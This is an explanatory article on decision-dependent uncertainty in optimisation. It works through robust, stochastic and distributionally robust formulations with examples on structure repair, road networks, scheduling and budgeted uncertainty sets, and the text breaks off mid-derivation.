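# Decision-dependent uncertainty in optimisation

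## Choosing when the choice changes what is uncertain

Decision-dependent uncertainty is uncertainty whose possible values, probabilities or time of discovery depend on a decision not yet made. It is a concept in mathematical optimisation, the study of how to find the best choice within stated limits. A council that reinforces a road limits how long a flood can delay traffic there, and a shop that raises a price changes how many customers are likely to come. A homeowner who pays for a survey learns the cost of a repair before committing to it, but the survey doesn't change that cost. Many authors call this "endogenous uncertainty". The opposite is fixed uncertainty, also called exogenous or decision-independent uncertainty, which no decision in the model affects.

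### Optimisation when some of the data are unknown

An optimisation problem has decision variables, which are the numbers someone chooses; an objective, which is the quantity to minimise or maximise; and constraints, which are conditions that any acceptable choice must meet. A bakery deciding how much flour to buy has a continuous variable, since the answer could be 41.7 kilograms as well as 42. A council deciding whether to build a bridge has an integer variable, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Problems with many integer variables can take a computer a very long time to solve, because it can't move gradually from 0 to 1 and track how the objective changes. Decisions that influence uncertainty are often yes-or-no choices, such as whether to reinforce a structure or carry out a survey.

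A planner chooses a decision x from the set X of decisions that satisfy the constraints. The resulting cost, f(x, ξ), also depends on an uncertain quantity ξ (the Greek letter xi). If the planner knew ξ, they would minimise f(x, ξ) over X. Because they don't, each x has a range of possible costs, and the planner must first decide how to compare these ranges. Zeng and Wang (2022), in *Two-Stage Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Uncertainty*, name three popular ways to do this.

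Robust optimisation works with an uncertainty set U, the set of values of ξ against which the decision must hold good. The best decision is the one whose worst outcome over that set is best:

min over x ∈ X of [ max over ξ ∈ U of f(x, ξ) ]

No probabilities enter. Where ξ appears in a constraint, the constraint has to hold for every value in U.

In stochastic programming the planner knows a probability distribution P for ξ and looks for the best expected outcome, where E_P denotes the average weighted by P:

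min over x ∈ X of E_P[ f(x, ξ) ]

Distributionally robust optimisation suits a planner who has some idea of the probabilities but trusts no single distribution. The planner collects the distributions considered possible in an ambiguity set 𝒫 and guards against the worst of them:

min over x ∈ X of [ max over P ∈ 𝒫 of E_P[ f(x, ξ) ] ]

If 𝒫 contains only one distribution, the formula becomes the stochastic programming one. If 𝒫 contains every distribution on U, the worst distribution puts all its weight on the worst value, so the formula becomes the robust one.

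The criteria can lead to different choices from the same facts. Suppose a boiler repair will cost between 100 and 140, and a replacement costs exactly 130. Robust optimisation selects the replacement, because 130 is less than the repair's worst case of 140. If every repair cost in the range is equally likely, the average is 120 and stochastic programming selects the repair. If the planner knows only that the average lies between 115 and 125, distributionally robust optimisation compares the highest possible average, 125, with 130 and also selects the repair.

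In all of these formulas, U, P or 𝒫 is fixed before x is chosen and is the same for every x. Pantuso and Hewitt (2025), in *The L-Shaped Method for Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, call this a "fundamental assumption" of the stochastic version. The assumption is often reasonable. Wind speed, for example, does not depend on anyone's plans. Arslan, Dowson and Morton (2024), in *An SDDP Algorithm for Multistage Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, give the examples of a hydroelectric operator, whose water releases may have no effect on future rain and snowmelt, and an investor whose trades are too small to move the market. Similarly, the textbook newsvendor must order papers before knowing demand, but the order does not affect that demand.

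The same paper gives advertisers and public health officials as examples of people for whom the assumption is odd, since their purpose is to change how a population behaves. If officials are choosing among measures to reduce the demand for hospital beds, an epidemic model that holds that demand fixed leaves out the effect they are trying to achieve. Zeng and Wang add a less obvious case from transport planning. A wider highway attracts traffic that would not otherwise have existed, so if a planner sizes the road for a fixed forecast of demand, building it makes the forecast wrong.

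### A repair that costs between 100 and 140

In a small example, a structure will need a repair costing between 100 and 140. The owner can pay 10 now to reinforce it, which limits the repair cost to 115.

| Repair cost | Total without reinforcement | Total with reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 110 |
| 115 | 115 | 125 |
| 130 | 130 | cannot occur |
| 140 | 140 | cannot occur |
| Worst total | 140 | 125 |

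Reinforcement is the better robust choice because the worst total in its column is 15 lower than the worst total in the other. A row-by-row comparison misses this advantage. At every repair cost up to 115, reinforcement leaves the owner exactly 10 worse off, and above 115 there is no reinforced outcome to compare. A planner who applies the standard robust formula, with U running from 100 to 140 for both options, gets a worst total of 150 for reinforcement and rejects it. That total cannot occur, because it assumes a repair cost of 140 and reinforcement prevents any repair cost above 115.

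Comparing options row by row is an old method and usually a sound one. It relies on a principle that decision theorists call dominance: if one act turns out better than another in every possible state of the world, it is the better choice. Whether this principle holds depends on what counts as a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the states in Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the best-known account of rational choice under uncertainty, as "the features of the world that the agent has no control over". An act assigns an outcome to each state, and its expected utility weights the utilities of those outcomes by the probabilities of the states. Each state has the same probability whichever act is chosen. Rain fits this scheme because carrying an umbrella does not alter the weather, but the repair cost does not fit because the owner has some control over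 it.

The mistake is familiar outside engineering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. He has overlooked that studying raises his chance of passing. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student in a similar position illustrates the rule that the states in a decision table must be independent of the acts.

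One might reply that the owner has drawn up the wrong table, and that the state should be the bill that *would* arrive without reinforcement, which the owner does not control. If reinforcement reduces any bill above 115 to 115, both columns can be filled in. Compared with not reinforcing, reinforcement costs the owner 10 more when the unreduced bill is 115 or less, the same when it is 125, and 15 less when it is 140. Neither option dominates, and Savage's scheme applies. The philosopher David Lewis generalised this move in 1981 by taking states to be complete hypotheses about how the things an agent cares about depend on what the agent does.

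A modeller can sometimes remove decision-dependent uncertainty by describing the problem differently. Hellemo, Barton and Tomasgard (2018), in *Decision-dependent probabilities in stochastic programs with recourse*, discuss the design of a dam. The river's flow does not depend on the dam's design, so treating the inflow as the uncertain quantity gives an ordinary problem with fixed uncertainty. If the modeller instead treats the same dam's failure as the uncertain event, the probability of failure depends on the design.

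The first drawback of the redescription is that the owner must know what reinforcement would do to each possible bill, whereas the worst-case comparison needed only the cap of 115. Suppose that without reinforcement every bill between 100 and 140 is equally likely. If reinforcement only reduces bills above 115 to 115, it saves about 7.8 on average, which is less than the 10 it costs. If it instead makes every bill between 100 and 115 equally likely, the average bill drops from 120 to 107.5, a saving of 12.5. The cap is the same in both cases, but reinforcement lowers the expected total cost only in the second.

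The other difficulty is mathematical. Dupačová, in *Optimization under Exogenous and Endogenous Uncertainty*, describes transformations that move the influence of x from the distribution into the cost function, leaving a problem with a fixed distribution. They work under specific assumptions, and the new cost function may lack convenient properties of the old one, the most valued being convexity. A convex cost function is bowl-shaped, so a point that no small step can improve is the best point overall, and many efficient optimisation methods rely on this. With a fixed distribution, if the cost is convex in x for each value of the uncertain quantity, the expected cost is convex too. Dupačová notes that this is no longer guaranteed when the distribution depends on x. The planner has to account for the dependence in either the cost function or the distribution, and it is often more natural to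 leave it in the distribution, where an engineer or a marketing department can help describe it.

### Possible values, probabilities and timing

A decision can affect uncertainty by changing which values are possible, how likely they are, or when someone learns the true one. In the repair example, reinforcement rules out a bill of 140. Routine maintenance might leave that bill possible but make it less likely. A survey lets the owner learn the bill earlier, without changing the possible values or their probabilities.

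The criterion determines which of these effects a model can capture. In a purely robust model, maintenance that makes the worst bill rarer without excluding it only adds to the owner's costs, since the worst bill is still 140. A stochastic model counts the lower probability as a benefit. When a model includes probabilities, removing a value is the same as giving it probability zero, as Zeng and Wang point out for distributionally robust models. The distinction between what is possible and what is probable therefore matters most in robust optimisation, which doesn't use probabilities.

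Decisions that affect when an unknown is revealed are harder to fit into a standard model. In a standard model with several stages, the modeller fixes in advance the stage at which each unknown is revealed. Goel and Grossmann, in *A Lagrangean Duality based Branch and Bound for Solving Linear Stochastic Programs*, study planning problems in which decisions affect when some of the unknowns are revealed, and they state that the standard stochastic programming approach cannot be used for them. Oil and gas exploration is the usual example. Hellemo and colleagues observe that a test well does not change how much petroleum is in the ground, but a company that does not drill will not find out how much there is. Their example also shows that one decision can have more than one kind of effect. Some drilling methods risk opening leaks between layers of rock, which would put part of the petroleum out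 of reach, so the choice of method can change the recoverable amount as well as reveal it.

Decision-dependent uncertainty is easy to confuse with recourse, which is a standard part of optimisation under fixed uncertainty. A recourse decision is taken after the uncertain quantity becomes known. In the two-stage stochastic programme that Pantuso and Hewitt take as their starting point, the planner chooses x, learns ξ, and then chooses the best second decision y given both. The objective is the cost of x plus the expected cost of y. The first decision determines which second decisions are available and what they cost, but it does not affect ξ, which follows the distribution P whatever x is.

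If the repairer in the boiler example always gives a binding quote before starting work, the owner can wait for the quote and buy the replacement for 130 if the quote is higher. This lowers the most the owner could pay from 140 to 130, but the quote can still be anywhere between 100 and 140, with the same probabilities. Recourse changes the owner's exposure to the uncertainty but not the uncertainty itself. If the owner must order a survey to get a quote, ordering it is an observation decision, because it determines whether the owner will have a quote to use in the recourse decision. If all repair costs in the range are equally likely, the survey is worth 1.25 on average, the saving from avoiding repairs that would have cost more than 130.

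A model can have decision-dependent uncertainty, decisions that adapt to the outcome, or both. In *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, Nohadani and Sharma (2016) study robust problems in which x changes the uncertainty set but no decision adapts to the outcome. In the classical two-stage model, the second-stage decision adapts to the outcome, but the uncertainty set or distribution is fixed. Zeng and Wang's model has both features, and the classical two-stage robust model is the special case in which the uncertainty set is the same for every x.

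### How the subject took shape

George Dantzig and E. M. L. Beale independently introduced stochastic programming in 1955, and for decades nearly all work on it concerned fixed uncertainty. The exceptions include a method Georg Pflug published in 1990 for controlling a simulated random process whose transitions depend on the decision, and a 1994 model by Zvi Artstein and Roger Wets of a decision-maker who can consult a sensor, for instance a newsvendor who polls customers before ordering. The study of decision-dependent uncertainty is usually traced to a 1998 paper by Tore Jonsbråten, Wets and David Woodruff, in which the cost of making a product stays uncertain until the firm makes it. According to Hellemo and colleagues, this work gave a general formulation that includes the standard stochastic programme as a special case, and proposed dividing uncertainty into endogenous and exogenous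 types.

Later authors have not quite agreed on what kind of problem the 1998 paper was about. Hellemo and colleagues describe it as a model of when information arrives. In 2006, Dupačová placed it among problems with a finite list of distributions, where the decision about which products to make selects one from the list. Pantuso and Hewitt describe it as covering both the probabilities and the timing. The disagreement seems to be mostly about how to write the problem down. A firm that learns the costs of only the products it makes is choosing what to find out, and that choice can be written as a choice among distributions for the costs it will face.

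Dupačová's paper did much to organise the field by separating problems in which decisions change the parameters of a known type of distribution from those in which they select one distribution from a finite set. She treated decisions that change when uncertain values are discovered as a further complication. Hellemo and colleagues turned this into a numbered scheme in 2018. Type 1 covers decision-dependent probabilities, including a case they added in which a decision distorts or mixes distributions given in advance. Type 2 covers decision-dependent timing, and Type 3 combines the two. They said they knew of no published example of Type 3, which is hard to reconcile with Pantuso and Hewitt's reading of the 1998 paper. They also suggested that robust problems with decision-dependent uncertainty sets might count as a Type 4.

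Robust optimisation took up decision-dependent uncertainty late. Allen Soyster's original robust formulation dates from 1973, but the earliest decision-dependent sets in the surveys by Nohadani and Sharma and by Zeng and Wang are from 2012. Simon Spacey and colleagues used those sets to divide a program's code among several processors without knowing the order in which the pieces would run. In 2013 and 2014, Michael Poss studied problems in which the decision changes the uncertainty budget, a cap on the total deviation of all uncertain quantities. Nohadani and Sharma noted that every earlier approach had modelled the dependence in a specific context, often for a single application, and they set out to treat robust linear problems in general. They also had a practical motive, because robust solutions have a reputation for excessive caution and a planner who can pay to shrink the uncertainty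 set can use a less conservative solution.

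## Uncertainty sets that depend on the decision

Reinforcing the structure in the repair example lowered the largest possible bill from 140 to 115. To put this into a robust model, the modeller replaces the fixed uncertainty set U with U(x), a rule that gives a set for each decision x. Nohadani and Sharma do this for linear problems, where the objective and the constraints are weighted sums:

min over x, y of c·x + f·y

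subject to aᵢ·x + ξᵢ·y ≤ bᵢ for every ξᵢ in Uᵢ(x), i = 1, …, m

The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The decision x influences the uncertainty, and y contains all other decisions. The costs c and f and the numbers aᵢ and bᵢ are known, while ξᵢ lists the uncertain coefficients in constraint i. The model is single-stage because the planner chooses x and y together before learning any ξᵢ. A pair (x, y) is acceptable only if every constraint holds for every value in the set that x produces.

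Although the uncertainty appears only in the constraints, the model also covers uncertain costs. The modeller replaces the uncertain cost in the objective with a variable t and requires t to be at least as large as that cost for every possible ξ. The repair problem becomes to minimise 10x + t subject to ξ ≤ t for every ξ in U(x). The smallest acceptable t is the largest possible bill, so the worst totals are still 140 and 125.

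### How a decision moves the set

U(x) could have any shape. Nohadani and Sharma mostly work with polyhedra, which are regions with flat faces, and let the decision move the faces:

U(x) = { ξ : Dξ ≤ d + Δx }

Each row of this system is one inequality. The matrix D determines which combination of uncertain quantities the row limits, and d holds the limits that apply when x is zero. An entry of Δ is the amount by which one unit of one decision moves one limit. The repair bill needs two rows, ξ ≤ 140 − 25x for the upper limit and −ξ ≤ −100 for the lower one, so Δ has the entries −25 and 0. Other entries would describe other kinds of work on the structure:

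| Entry of Δ for the upper limit | Entry of Δ for the lower limit | Possible bills when x = 1 | Effect on the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| −25 | 0 | 100 to 115 | shrinks |
| 20 | 0 | 100 to 160 | grows |
| −25 | 25 | 75 to 115 | shifts down by 25 |

The constraint for the lower limit has a minus sign in front of ξ, so a positive entry in Δ lowers that limit. In general, a decision whose entries in Δ are all zero or negative can only shrink the set, and one whose entries are all zero or positive can only enlarge it. A decision shifts the set by a vector s without changing its shape if its column of Δ equals Ds. In the last row of the table, s is −25 and D has entries 1 and −1, so the entries of Ds are −25 and 25.

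Δ has to come from data or from knowledge of the application, and errors in it carry over to the solution. *Optimization under Variable Uncertainty* (Sharma, 2020) extends the model to decisions whose influence on the set is itself uncertain.

A planner who does not want to model the dependence can use one fixed set instead. Zeng and Wang show that enlarging the uncertainty set for every x never lowers the optimal worst-case cost. A fixed set that contains U(x) for every x is therefore safe, though it may be too cautious, as the range from 100 to 140 was in the repair example. Today's range is safe to use as the fixed set only if no available decision can push ξ outside it. If the work in the second row of the table is an option, a planner who assumes bills of 100 to 140 is not protected against a bill of 160.

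### Paying to lower individual limits

The most direct design lets the planner pay to reduce the largest possible deviation of chosen quantities. Nohadani and Sharma use a road network to illustrate this for disaster planning. An authority can strengthen some roads before a flood or an earthquake, and travellers pay for the work through taxes or tolls. In the example, a traveller wants the shortest route from A to B. The nominal road lengths are A-C 31, C-B 64, A-E 15.3, E-C 16, E-F 23, F-G 20.6, G-H 25.5 and H-B 13.

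Each road e can turn out up to half as long again, so its length is its nominal value times (1 + 0.5ξₑ), with ξₑ between 0 and 1. The uncertainty budget Γ is 1, which means that the ξₑ of all roads together add up to at most 1. One road can deviate fully, or several can deviate in part. The planner may strengthen one road, which reduces its largest ξₑ from 1 to 0.2:

U(x) = { ξ : 0 ≤ ξₑ ≤ 1 − 0.8xₑ for every road e, and Σξₑ ≤ 1 }

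Three routes are worth considering. For each, the last column below gives the worst-case length after strengthening the road that helps that route most.

| Route | Nominal length | Worst case, no road strengthened | Worst case, one road strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-C-B | 95 | 127 | 113.8 (C-B) |
| A-E-C-B | 95.3 | 127.3 | 108.1 (C-B) |
| A-E-F-G-H-B | 97.4 | 110.15 | 109.15 (G-H) |

When no road deviates, A-C-B is the shortest route, but C-B makes up two-thirds of it. A full deviation on C-B adds 32, for a total of 127. Standard robust optimisation selects A-E-F-G-H-B, whose longest road is G-H. A full deviation there adds only 12.75, for a total of 110.15.

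Strengthening C-B limits that road's deviation to 0.2, which adds at most 6.4 to any route through it, but the remaining 0.8 of the budget can fall elsewhere. On A-C-B it falls on A-C and adds 12.4, for a total of 113.8. On A-E-C-B the worst place for it is E-C, where it adds only 6.4 because the road is shorter. The total is then 15.3 + 1.4 × 16 + 1.1 × 64 = 108.1, the lowest worst-case total available. (Nohadani and Sharma's text gives 108.5 in one place, but their table has 108.1.) The detour through E is 0.3 longer than the direct road to C, but it is worth taking because it splits that stretch into two short roads.

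The best plan gives 108.1. It strengthens a road that the standard robust route doesn't use, and a planner finds it only by choosing the route and the road to strengthen together. A planner who first fixed the robust route and then looked for a road on it to strengthen would choose G-H and get 109.15. Fixing the nominally shortest route first would give 113.8.

Nohadani and Sharma define two quantities for comparisons like this. The price of robustness is the optimal value of the standard robust problem minus the optimal value when nothing deviates, here 110.15 − 95 = 15.15. The benefit of interaction is the optimal value of the standard robust problem minus the optimal value when the planner can also influence the uncertainty, here 110.15 − 108.1 = 2.05. The example treats strengthening as free, so strengthening is worth at most 2.05 units of length to the planner. Both figures concern worst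 cases. On an ordinary day, a traveller on the standard robust route drives 2.4 units further than necessary, compared with 0.3 on the route with C-B strengthened.

The benefit of 2.05 is small mainly because Γ is small. If Γ is 2, the best worst case is 121.65 without strengthening and 115.82 with it, a benefit of 5.83. If Γ is 5, every road on any of the three routes can deviate fully at once, so spreading the journey over many short roads offers no protection. A-C-B is again the best route, with a worst case of 142.5 without strengthening and 116.9 with it. The benefit rises to 25.6 because the other roads already deviate fully, so strengthening C-B cannot shift any deviation onto them.

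On randomly generated networks, Nohadani and Sharma again found that the average benefit rose with Γ and then levelled off. The benefit shrank as strengthening became more expensive. On networks of 30 nodes scattered over a square 100 units wide, with Γ at 12, strengthening reduced the average total cost as long as it cost no more than about 4 per road.

In *A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems*, Lefebvre, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) count this as one of the two most common designs in the field. They also use a version in which each quantity deviates either fully or not at all, and paying to protect a quantity prevents it from deviating.

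### Budgets that grow with the number of items chosen

In the other common design, the decision changes the budget Γ but not the individual limits. Poss introduced it on probabilistic grounds for combinatorial problems, where the planner selects items from a list, such as roads for a route or objects for a container.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, who introduced budgeted uncertainty sets in the early 2000s, also showed how to choose Γ. Suppose that each item's cost deviates from its nominal value by a random fraction, between −1 and 1, of its largest deviation. Suppose also that the fractions are independent of each other and symmetric around zero. For a selection of k items, the planner computes the worst-case cost under a budget of Γ. The probability that the actual cost exceeds this figure is at most exp(−Γ²/2k). To keep the probability below a chosen level ε, the planner sets the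 bound equal to ε and solves for Γ:

Γ = √(−2 ln(ε) × k)

For ε = 5 per cent this is about 2.45 × √k. The budget grows more slowly than k because independent deviations tend to partly cancel.

A planner who has to fix Γ in advance doesn't yet know k, and can only be safe for every possible selection by replacing k with n, the total number of items. For a network of 400 roads, this gives a budget of about 49. If the best route uses 25 roads, all 25 can then deviate fully, so the budget makes the model no less pessimistic than assuming the worst for every road. Poss (2013) points out in *Robust combinatorial optimization with cost uncertainty* that this is likely in network design, because the number of possible links can grow with the square of the number of places, while a typical solution uses only about as many links as there are places.

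Poss instead lets the budget depend on the selection, so a route with k roads has a budget of 2.45 × √k. The 25-road route now has a budget of about 12 rather than 49, with the same 95 per cent guarantee. Selections of five items or fewer gain nothing, because the formula gives them a budget larger than k and every item may still deviate fully.

The square root doesn't fit the form d + Δx, which allows only straight lines. For the numerical experiments, Poss solves the problem with the fixed budget, counts the items in the solution, and replaces the curve with its tangent at that number of items. At 25 items the tangent is about 6.1 + 0.245k, so each further item adds about 0.245 to the budget. The square-root curve bends downwards, so it never rises above its tangents and the approximate budget is never too small.

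How much this saves depends on the problem. An earlier paper by Poss, *Robust combinatorial optimization with variable budgeted uncertainty*, tested the idea on the knapsack problem, which is to pick the most valuable set of objects within a weight limit. The price of robustness fell by 18 per cent on average. In Poss's later experiments, on shortest paths and on networks designed to survive failures, total costs fell by anything from less than 1 per cent to 40 per cent. Poss also proves an upper limit on the saving, which is about 67 per cent of the cost for 400 items and ε = 5 per cent. Savings approach this limit only in extreme cases where all nominal costs are zero.

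Poss's model has a decision-dependent uncertainty set even though the decision has no influence on the underlying quantities. Strengthening a road changes the road, but choosing a route with 25 roads instead of 60 leaves the distribution of costs unchanged. The choice only affects how much deviation the planner must guard against to be 95 per cent sure.

The guarantee also relies heavily on independence. If one storm slows every road in a district, the deviations don't cancel, and a budget based on the square root of k is too small. In practice, choosing the budget often involves judgement. According to *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026), after more than twenty years of work it is still "largely unknown" how to construct these sets from data in a principled way.

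### Uncertainty that exists only if the planner acts

Some uncertain quantities have no meaning until the planner makes a particular choice. For example, a task can't start late if nobody has scheduled it. In *Robust Optimization of Schedules Affected by Uncertain Events*, Vujanic, Goulart and Morari design an uncertainty set for this situation.

Their introductory example has two tasks and four time slots. Task 2 must not start before Task 1, and it must start no later than one slot after Task 1 finishes. Task 1 might start one slot late. Modelling this delay as uncertainty about Task 1's duration does not protect the schedule against it. The duration appears only in the rule that limits how late Task 2 can start, and the worst case for that rule is the shortest duration, which is the nominal one. The robust problem is therefore identical to the original. It still allows both tasks to be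 scheduled for slot 1, in which case Task 2 starts first if Task 1 is late.

Vujanic and colleagues apply the disturbance to the decision itself. They write a start in slot 1 as (1, 0, 0, 0), with a 1 in the slot where the task begins. A delay of one slot adds the disturbance (−1, 1, 0, 0) and gives (0, 1, 0, 0), a start in slot 2. The same disturbance added to a planned start in slot 2 would give (−1, 2, 0, 0), which means nothing. The possible disturbances therefore have to depend on the schedule:

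W(x) = x₁W₁ ⊕ x₂W₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙWₙ

Each Wₖ is a list of the disturbances that can happen if the planner takes decision k, including zero for when everything goes to plan. If xₖ is 0, only zero remains from that list. The symbol ⊕ denotes a Minkowski sum, which contains every total formed by taking one entry from each list.

Delays that sound similar can require different lists. If the delay is either zero or exactly two slots, the list for a start in slot 1 contains the zero vector and (−1, 0, 1, 0). If the delay can be anything up to two slots, the list must also include (−1, 1, 0, 0), and the robust schedule may differ. In the original example, where the delay is one slot, the robust solution starts Task 2 at least one slot after the planned start of Task 1. It doesn't start Task 1 in slot 4, because a delay would push the task past the end of the schedule. It also keeps enough of any shared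 resource free in slot 2 in case a task planned for slot 1 is delayed.

Vujanic and colleagues tried the method on a ten-hour production plan for a small chemical plant. Protecting the plan against a one-hour delay in any heating task did not reduce the planned profit, since the heater had idle time. Keeping the option to move one of the reactions to a smaller reactor at short notice reduced it by roughly 9 per cent, because both reactors were already busy. However, these sums have no budget, so every scheduled task can suffer its worst disturbance at the same time. This assumption is pessimistic for a long schedule with many unreliable tasks.

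The opposite problem arises when a fixed set includes quantities that the decision has made irrelevant. Suppose a workshop can run three tasks in a day. Any task may finish up to 20 minutes early or late, but in the records the average overrun of the tasks run on a given day never exceeds 5 minutes. A modeller using a fixed set might limit the sum of the three overruns to 15 minutes. If the manager runs only two of the tasks, the model still includes an overrun for the third. In the model's worst case, the task that isn't run finishes 20 minutes early, so the other two can overrun by 35 minutes in total, although the records support a limit of only 10.

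Letting the decision remove the third task from the set corrects this. Let xᵢ be 1 if task i runs and 0 otherwise. The overrun of task i then lies between −20xᵢ and 20xᵢ, and the total overrun is at most 5(x₁ + x₂ + x₃). A task that doesn't run has zero overrun and adds nothing to the limit on the total. In *Robust Optimization for Decision-making under Endogenous Uncertainty*, Lappas and Gounaris (2018) develop decision-dependent polyhedral sets that remove this kind of unnecessary caution. In a related paper, *The Use of Decision-dependent Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization*, they call the irrelevant quantities "non-materialized" parameters. Their sets can also represent decisions that change how uncertain quantities vary together. For example, running two tasks on the same machine might make their delays correlated.

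### Moving a limit or changing its slope

All the polyhedral sets so far have the decision on the right-hand side of the inequalities. The decision moves a face of the set inwards or outwards, but the face keeps its direction. Zeng and Wang also allow the decision to change the coefficients on the left, so that the set becomes

U(x) = { ξ : F(x)ξ ≤ h + Gx }

Here h and G play the same roles as d and Δ, and F(x) replaces the fixed matrix D. Changing a coefficient tilts a face of the uncertainty set. Suppose an attacker has 10 units of effort to spend on two sites, and each unit of damage takes one unit of effort. The damage to the two sites, ξ₁ and ξ₂, then satisfies ξ₁ + ξ₂ ≤ 10. Hardening the first site doubles the effort needed to damage it, so the limit becomes 2ξ₁ + ξ₂ ≤ 10. The maximum damage to the first site falls from 10 to 5. The maximum for the second site is still 10, but the attacker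 can reach it only by spending no effort on the first.

The choice between the two forms can matter a great deal, as in the road network. In Nohadani and Sharma's version, strengthening C-B limits its deviation to 0.2 and leaves 0.8 of the budget for other roads. Suppose strengthening makes each unit of deviation on C-B use five units of budget, so that its term in the budget constraint becomes 5ξ. C-B can still deviate by at most 0.2, but that now uses the whole budget. On the route A-E-C-B, using the whole budget on one road adds either 6.4 to C-B or 8 to E-C, whereas in the first version both roads could gain 6.4 at once. The worst-case length falls from 108.1 to 103.3, and the benefit of interaction rises from 2.05 to 6.85.

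The right version depends on what the budget represents. If it represents an opponent's limited resources, it makes sense that a strengthened road would take more of them to damage. If it represents a belief that few roads will be seriously damaged in the same flood, strengthening one road gives no reason to expect less damage to the others, so the original version is more convincing.

Dependence on the left is the more general form. Zeng and Wang convert a set with both kinds into one with dependence only on the left by adding an artificial uncertain quantity that always equals 1 and has coefficients −Gx. The modeller must still treat the two kinds differently when replacing the worst case with ordinary constraints, which is the usual way to solve the problem.

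### Recovering a fixed set by a change of variable

The kind of redescription that gave the dam problem fixed uncertainty also works for some uncertainty sets. The modeller separates the part of the uncertain quantity that the decision controls from the part that it doesn't. Suppose a shop's demand follows

demand = 100 − 2 × price + ζ

where ζ (the Greek letter zeta) lies between −10 and 10 whatever the price is. The set of possible demands depends on the price: it runs from 50 to 70 at a price of 20, and from 40 to 60 at a price of 25. The set of possible values of ζ doesn't. If the shop treats ζ as the uncertain quantity and puts the formula wherever demand appeared, it has a standard robust problem with a fixed set. To be sure of meeting demand, for example, it must stock at least 110 − 2 × price.

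The lowest possible revenue at price p is p × (90 − 2p), which reaches its maximum of 1,012.5 at a price of 22.5. A shop that assumed demand would be between 50 and 70 at every price, which is the range for a price of 20, would calculate a lowest revenue of 50p and conclude that it should raise the price without limit.

This works so neatly because the price shifts the range without changing its width. Suppose the shop is less sure of demand at higher prices, and the range extends by half the price in each direction. The modeller can still write

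demand = 100 − 2 × price + 0.5 × price × ζ

with ζ between −1 and 1, and the set is again fixed. The decision now multiplies the uncertain quantity, however, so the price affects the safety margin as well as the expected level of demand. The lowest revenue becomes p × (100 − 2.5p), and the best price drops from 22.5 to 20. In this small problem the product causes no difficulty. If another decision also multiplies demand in a constraint, the margin contains a product of two decisions, and the problem is no longer linear.

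Zeng and Wang call this step "normalization". It applies when the decision sets a lower and upper limit for each uncertain quantity separately, and when the uncertainty set is a ball or ellipsoid and the decision affects only its centre and size. In electricity grids, for example, an operator decides in advance how much the output of wind and solar plants may vary and must then be able to cope with any output in that range.

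The same substitution can fail when a budget links the quantities. In the road network, writing each deviation as ξₑ = (1 − 0.8xₑ)ζₑ, with each ζₑ between 0 and 1 and their sum at most 1, keeps the set for ζ fixed and gives every road the right individual limit. But a deviation of 0.2 on the strengthened road now requires ζₑ to be 1, which uses up the whole budget. This turns Nohadani and Sharma's model into the one with a changed coefficient and gives 103.3 instead of the correct 108.1. To preserve the original model, the budget would have to apply to the sum of (1 − 0.8xₑ)ζₑ, which would make the set for ζ depend on the decision.

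Full protection avoids this difficulty. Suppose at most two of five bridges can fail, and the planner can make some of them safe. Zeng and Wang let the fixed set include failures of protected bridges, but multiply each failure by a variable that is 0 when the bridge is protected, so that its failure has no consequences. They call this "neutralization". If one protected and one unprotected bridge fail, the effect is the same as if only the unprotected bridge had failed, which was already a possible scenario. The method therefore requires that every subset of a possible set of failures is also possible.

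### When the set is empty

A decision-dependent set can fail in a way that a sensibly chosen fixed set doesn't. Suppose the owner in the repair example can buy two reinforcement measures for 10 each, and an engineer reports that either one lowers the largest possible bill by 25. The model adds the effects together:

100 ≤ ξ ≤ 140 − 25x₁ − 25x₂

With one measure, the largest bill is 115 and the worst total is 125. With both measures, the upper limit is 90 and the lower limit is still 100, so no number satisfies both inequalities and U(x) is empty.

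The constraint requires t to be at least ξ for every ξ in U(x). When U(x) is empty, the constraint holds vacuously for any t, because there is no ξ to violate it. The solver can therefore make t arbitrarily low. If the modeller has added the reasonable condition that a bill can't be negative, t becomes 0, and the solver reports, with no sign of an error, that both measures together guarantee a total cost of 20.

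The mistake is easy to spot in this example, but it may not be when there are many uncertain quantities, because each inequality can look sensible by itself. A forecast might put the total demand of three districts at 90 or more, while a water-saving campaign lowers the maximum in each district from 40 to 25. The three maxima then add up to only 75, so the set is empty. This can't happen in the road network or in the schedules of Vujanic and colleagues, because the set always includes the case where nothing deviates.

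For other sets, Zeng and Wang give a simple remedy. They state it for two-stage problems, but it works equally well in a single-stage model. The modeller adds a copy of the uncertain quantity, ξ′, which the planner chooses subject only to the condition that it lies in U(x). The copy appears nowhere else in the problem. If U(x) contains at least one value, the planner can set ξ′ to that value and the copy changes nothing. If U(x) is empty, no ξ′ meets the condition, so x is infeasible. In the repair example this excludes buying both measures, and the best remaining choice is one measure, with a worst-case total of 125.

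The remedy removes the false answer but doesn't correct the error that produced it. The owner can in fact buy both measures. If the bill would then be exactly 100, the total would be 120, which is better than 125, so the added condition has excluded the best choice. The error was to assume that the two effects add up in full. A modeller who knows that they don't can introduce a variable z that equals 1 exactly when the owner buys both measures, and write the upper limit as 140 − 25x₁ − 25x₂ + 10z. The limit is then 115 with one measure and 100 with both, and the set is never empty.

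## Turning the worst case into a problem a solver can handle

A robust constraint has to hold for every value of ξ in U(x), which usually means infinitely many inequalities. Solvers for linear and integer problems accept only a finite list. Since the constraint holds for every value exactly when it holds for the worst one, the modeller can write it as a single inequality:

a·x + [ max over ξ ∈ U(x) of ξ·y ] ≤ b

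This inequality contains an inner optimisation problem whose answer depends on x and y. The usual way to remove the inner problem is linear-programming duality, a method of proving that a maximum can't exceed a given number. Duality applies when the inner problem is linear and all its variables are continuous.

### A proof that nothing worse can happen

Take the route A-E-C-B in the road network, with C-B strengthened. A full deviation would add 7.65 to A-E, 8 to E-C and 32 to C-B, so the worst case is the largest value of

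7.65ξ_AE + 8ξ_EC + 32ξ_CB

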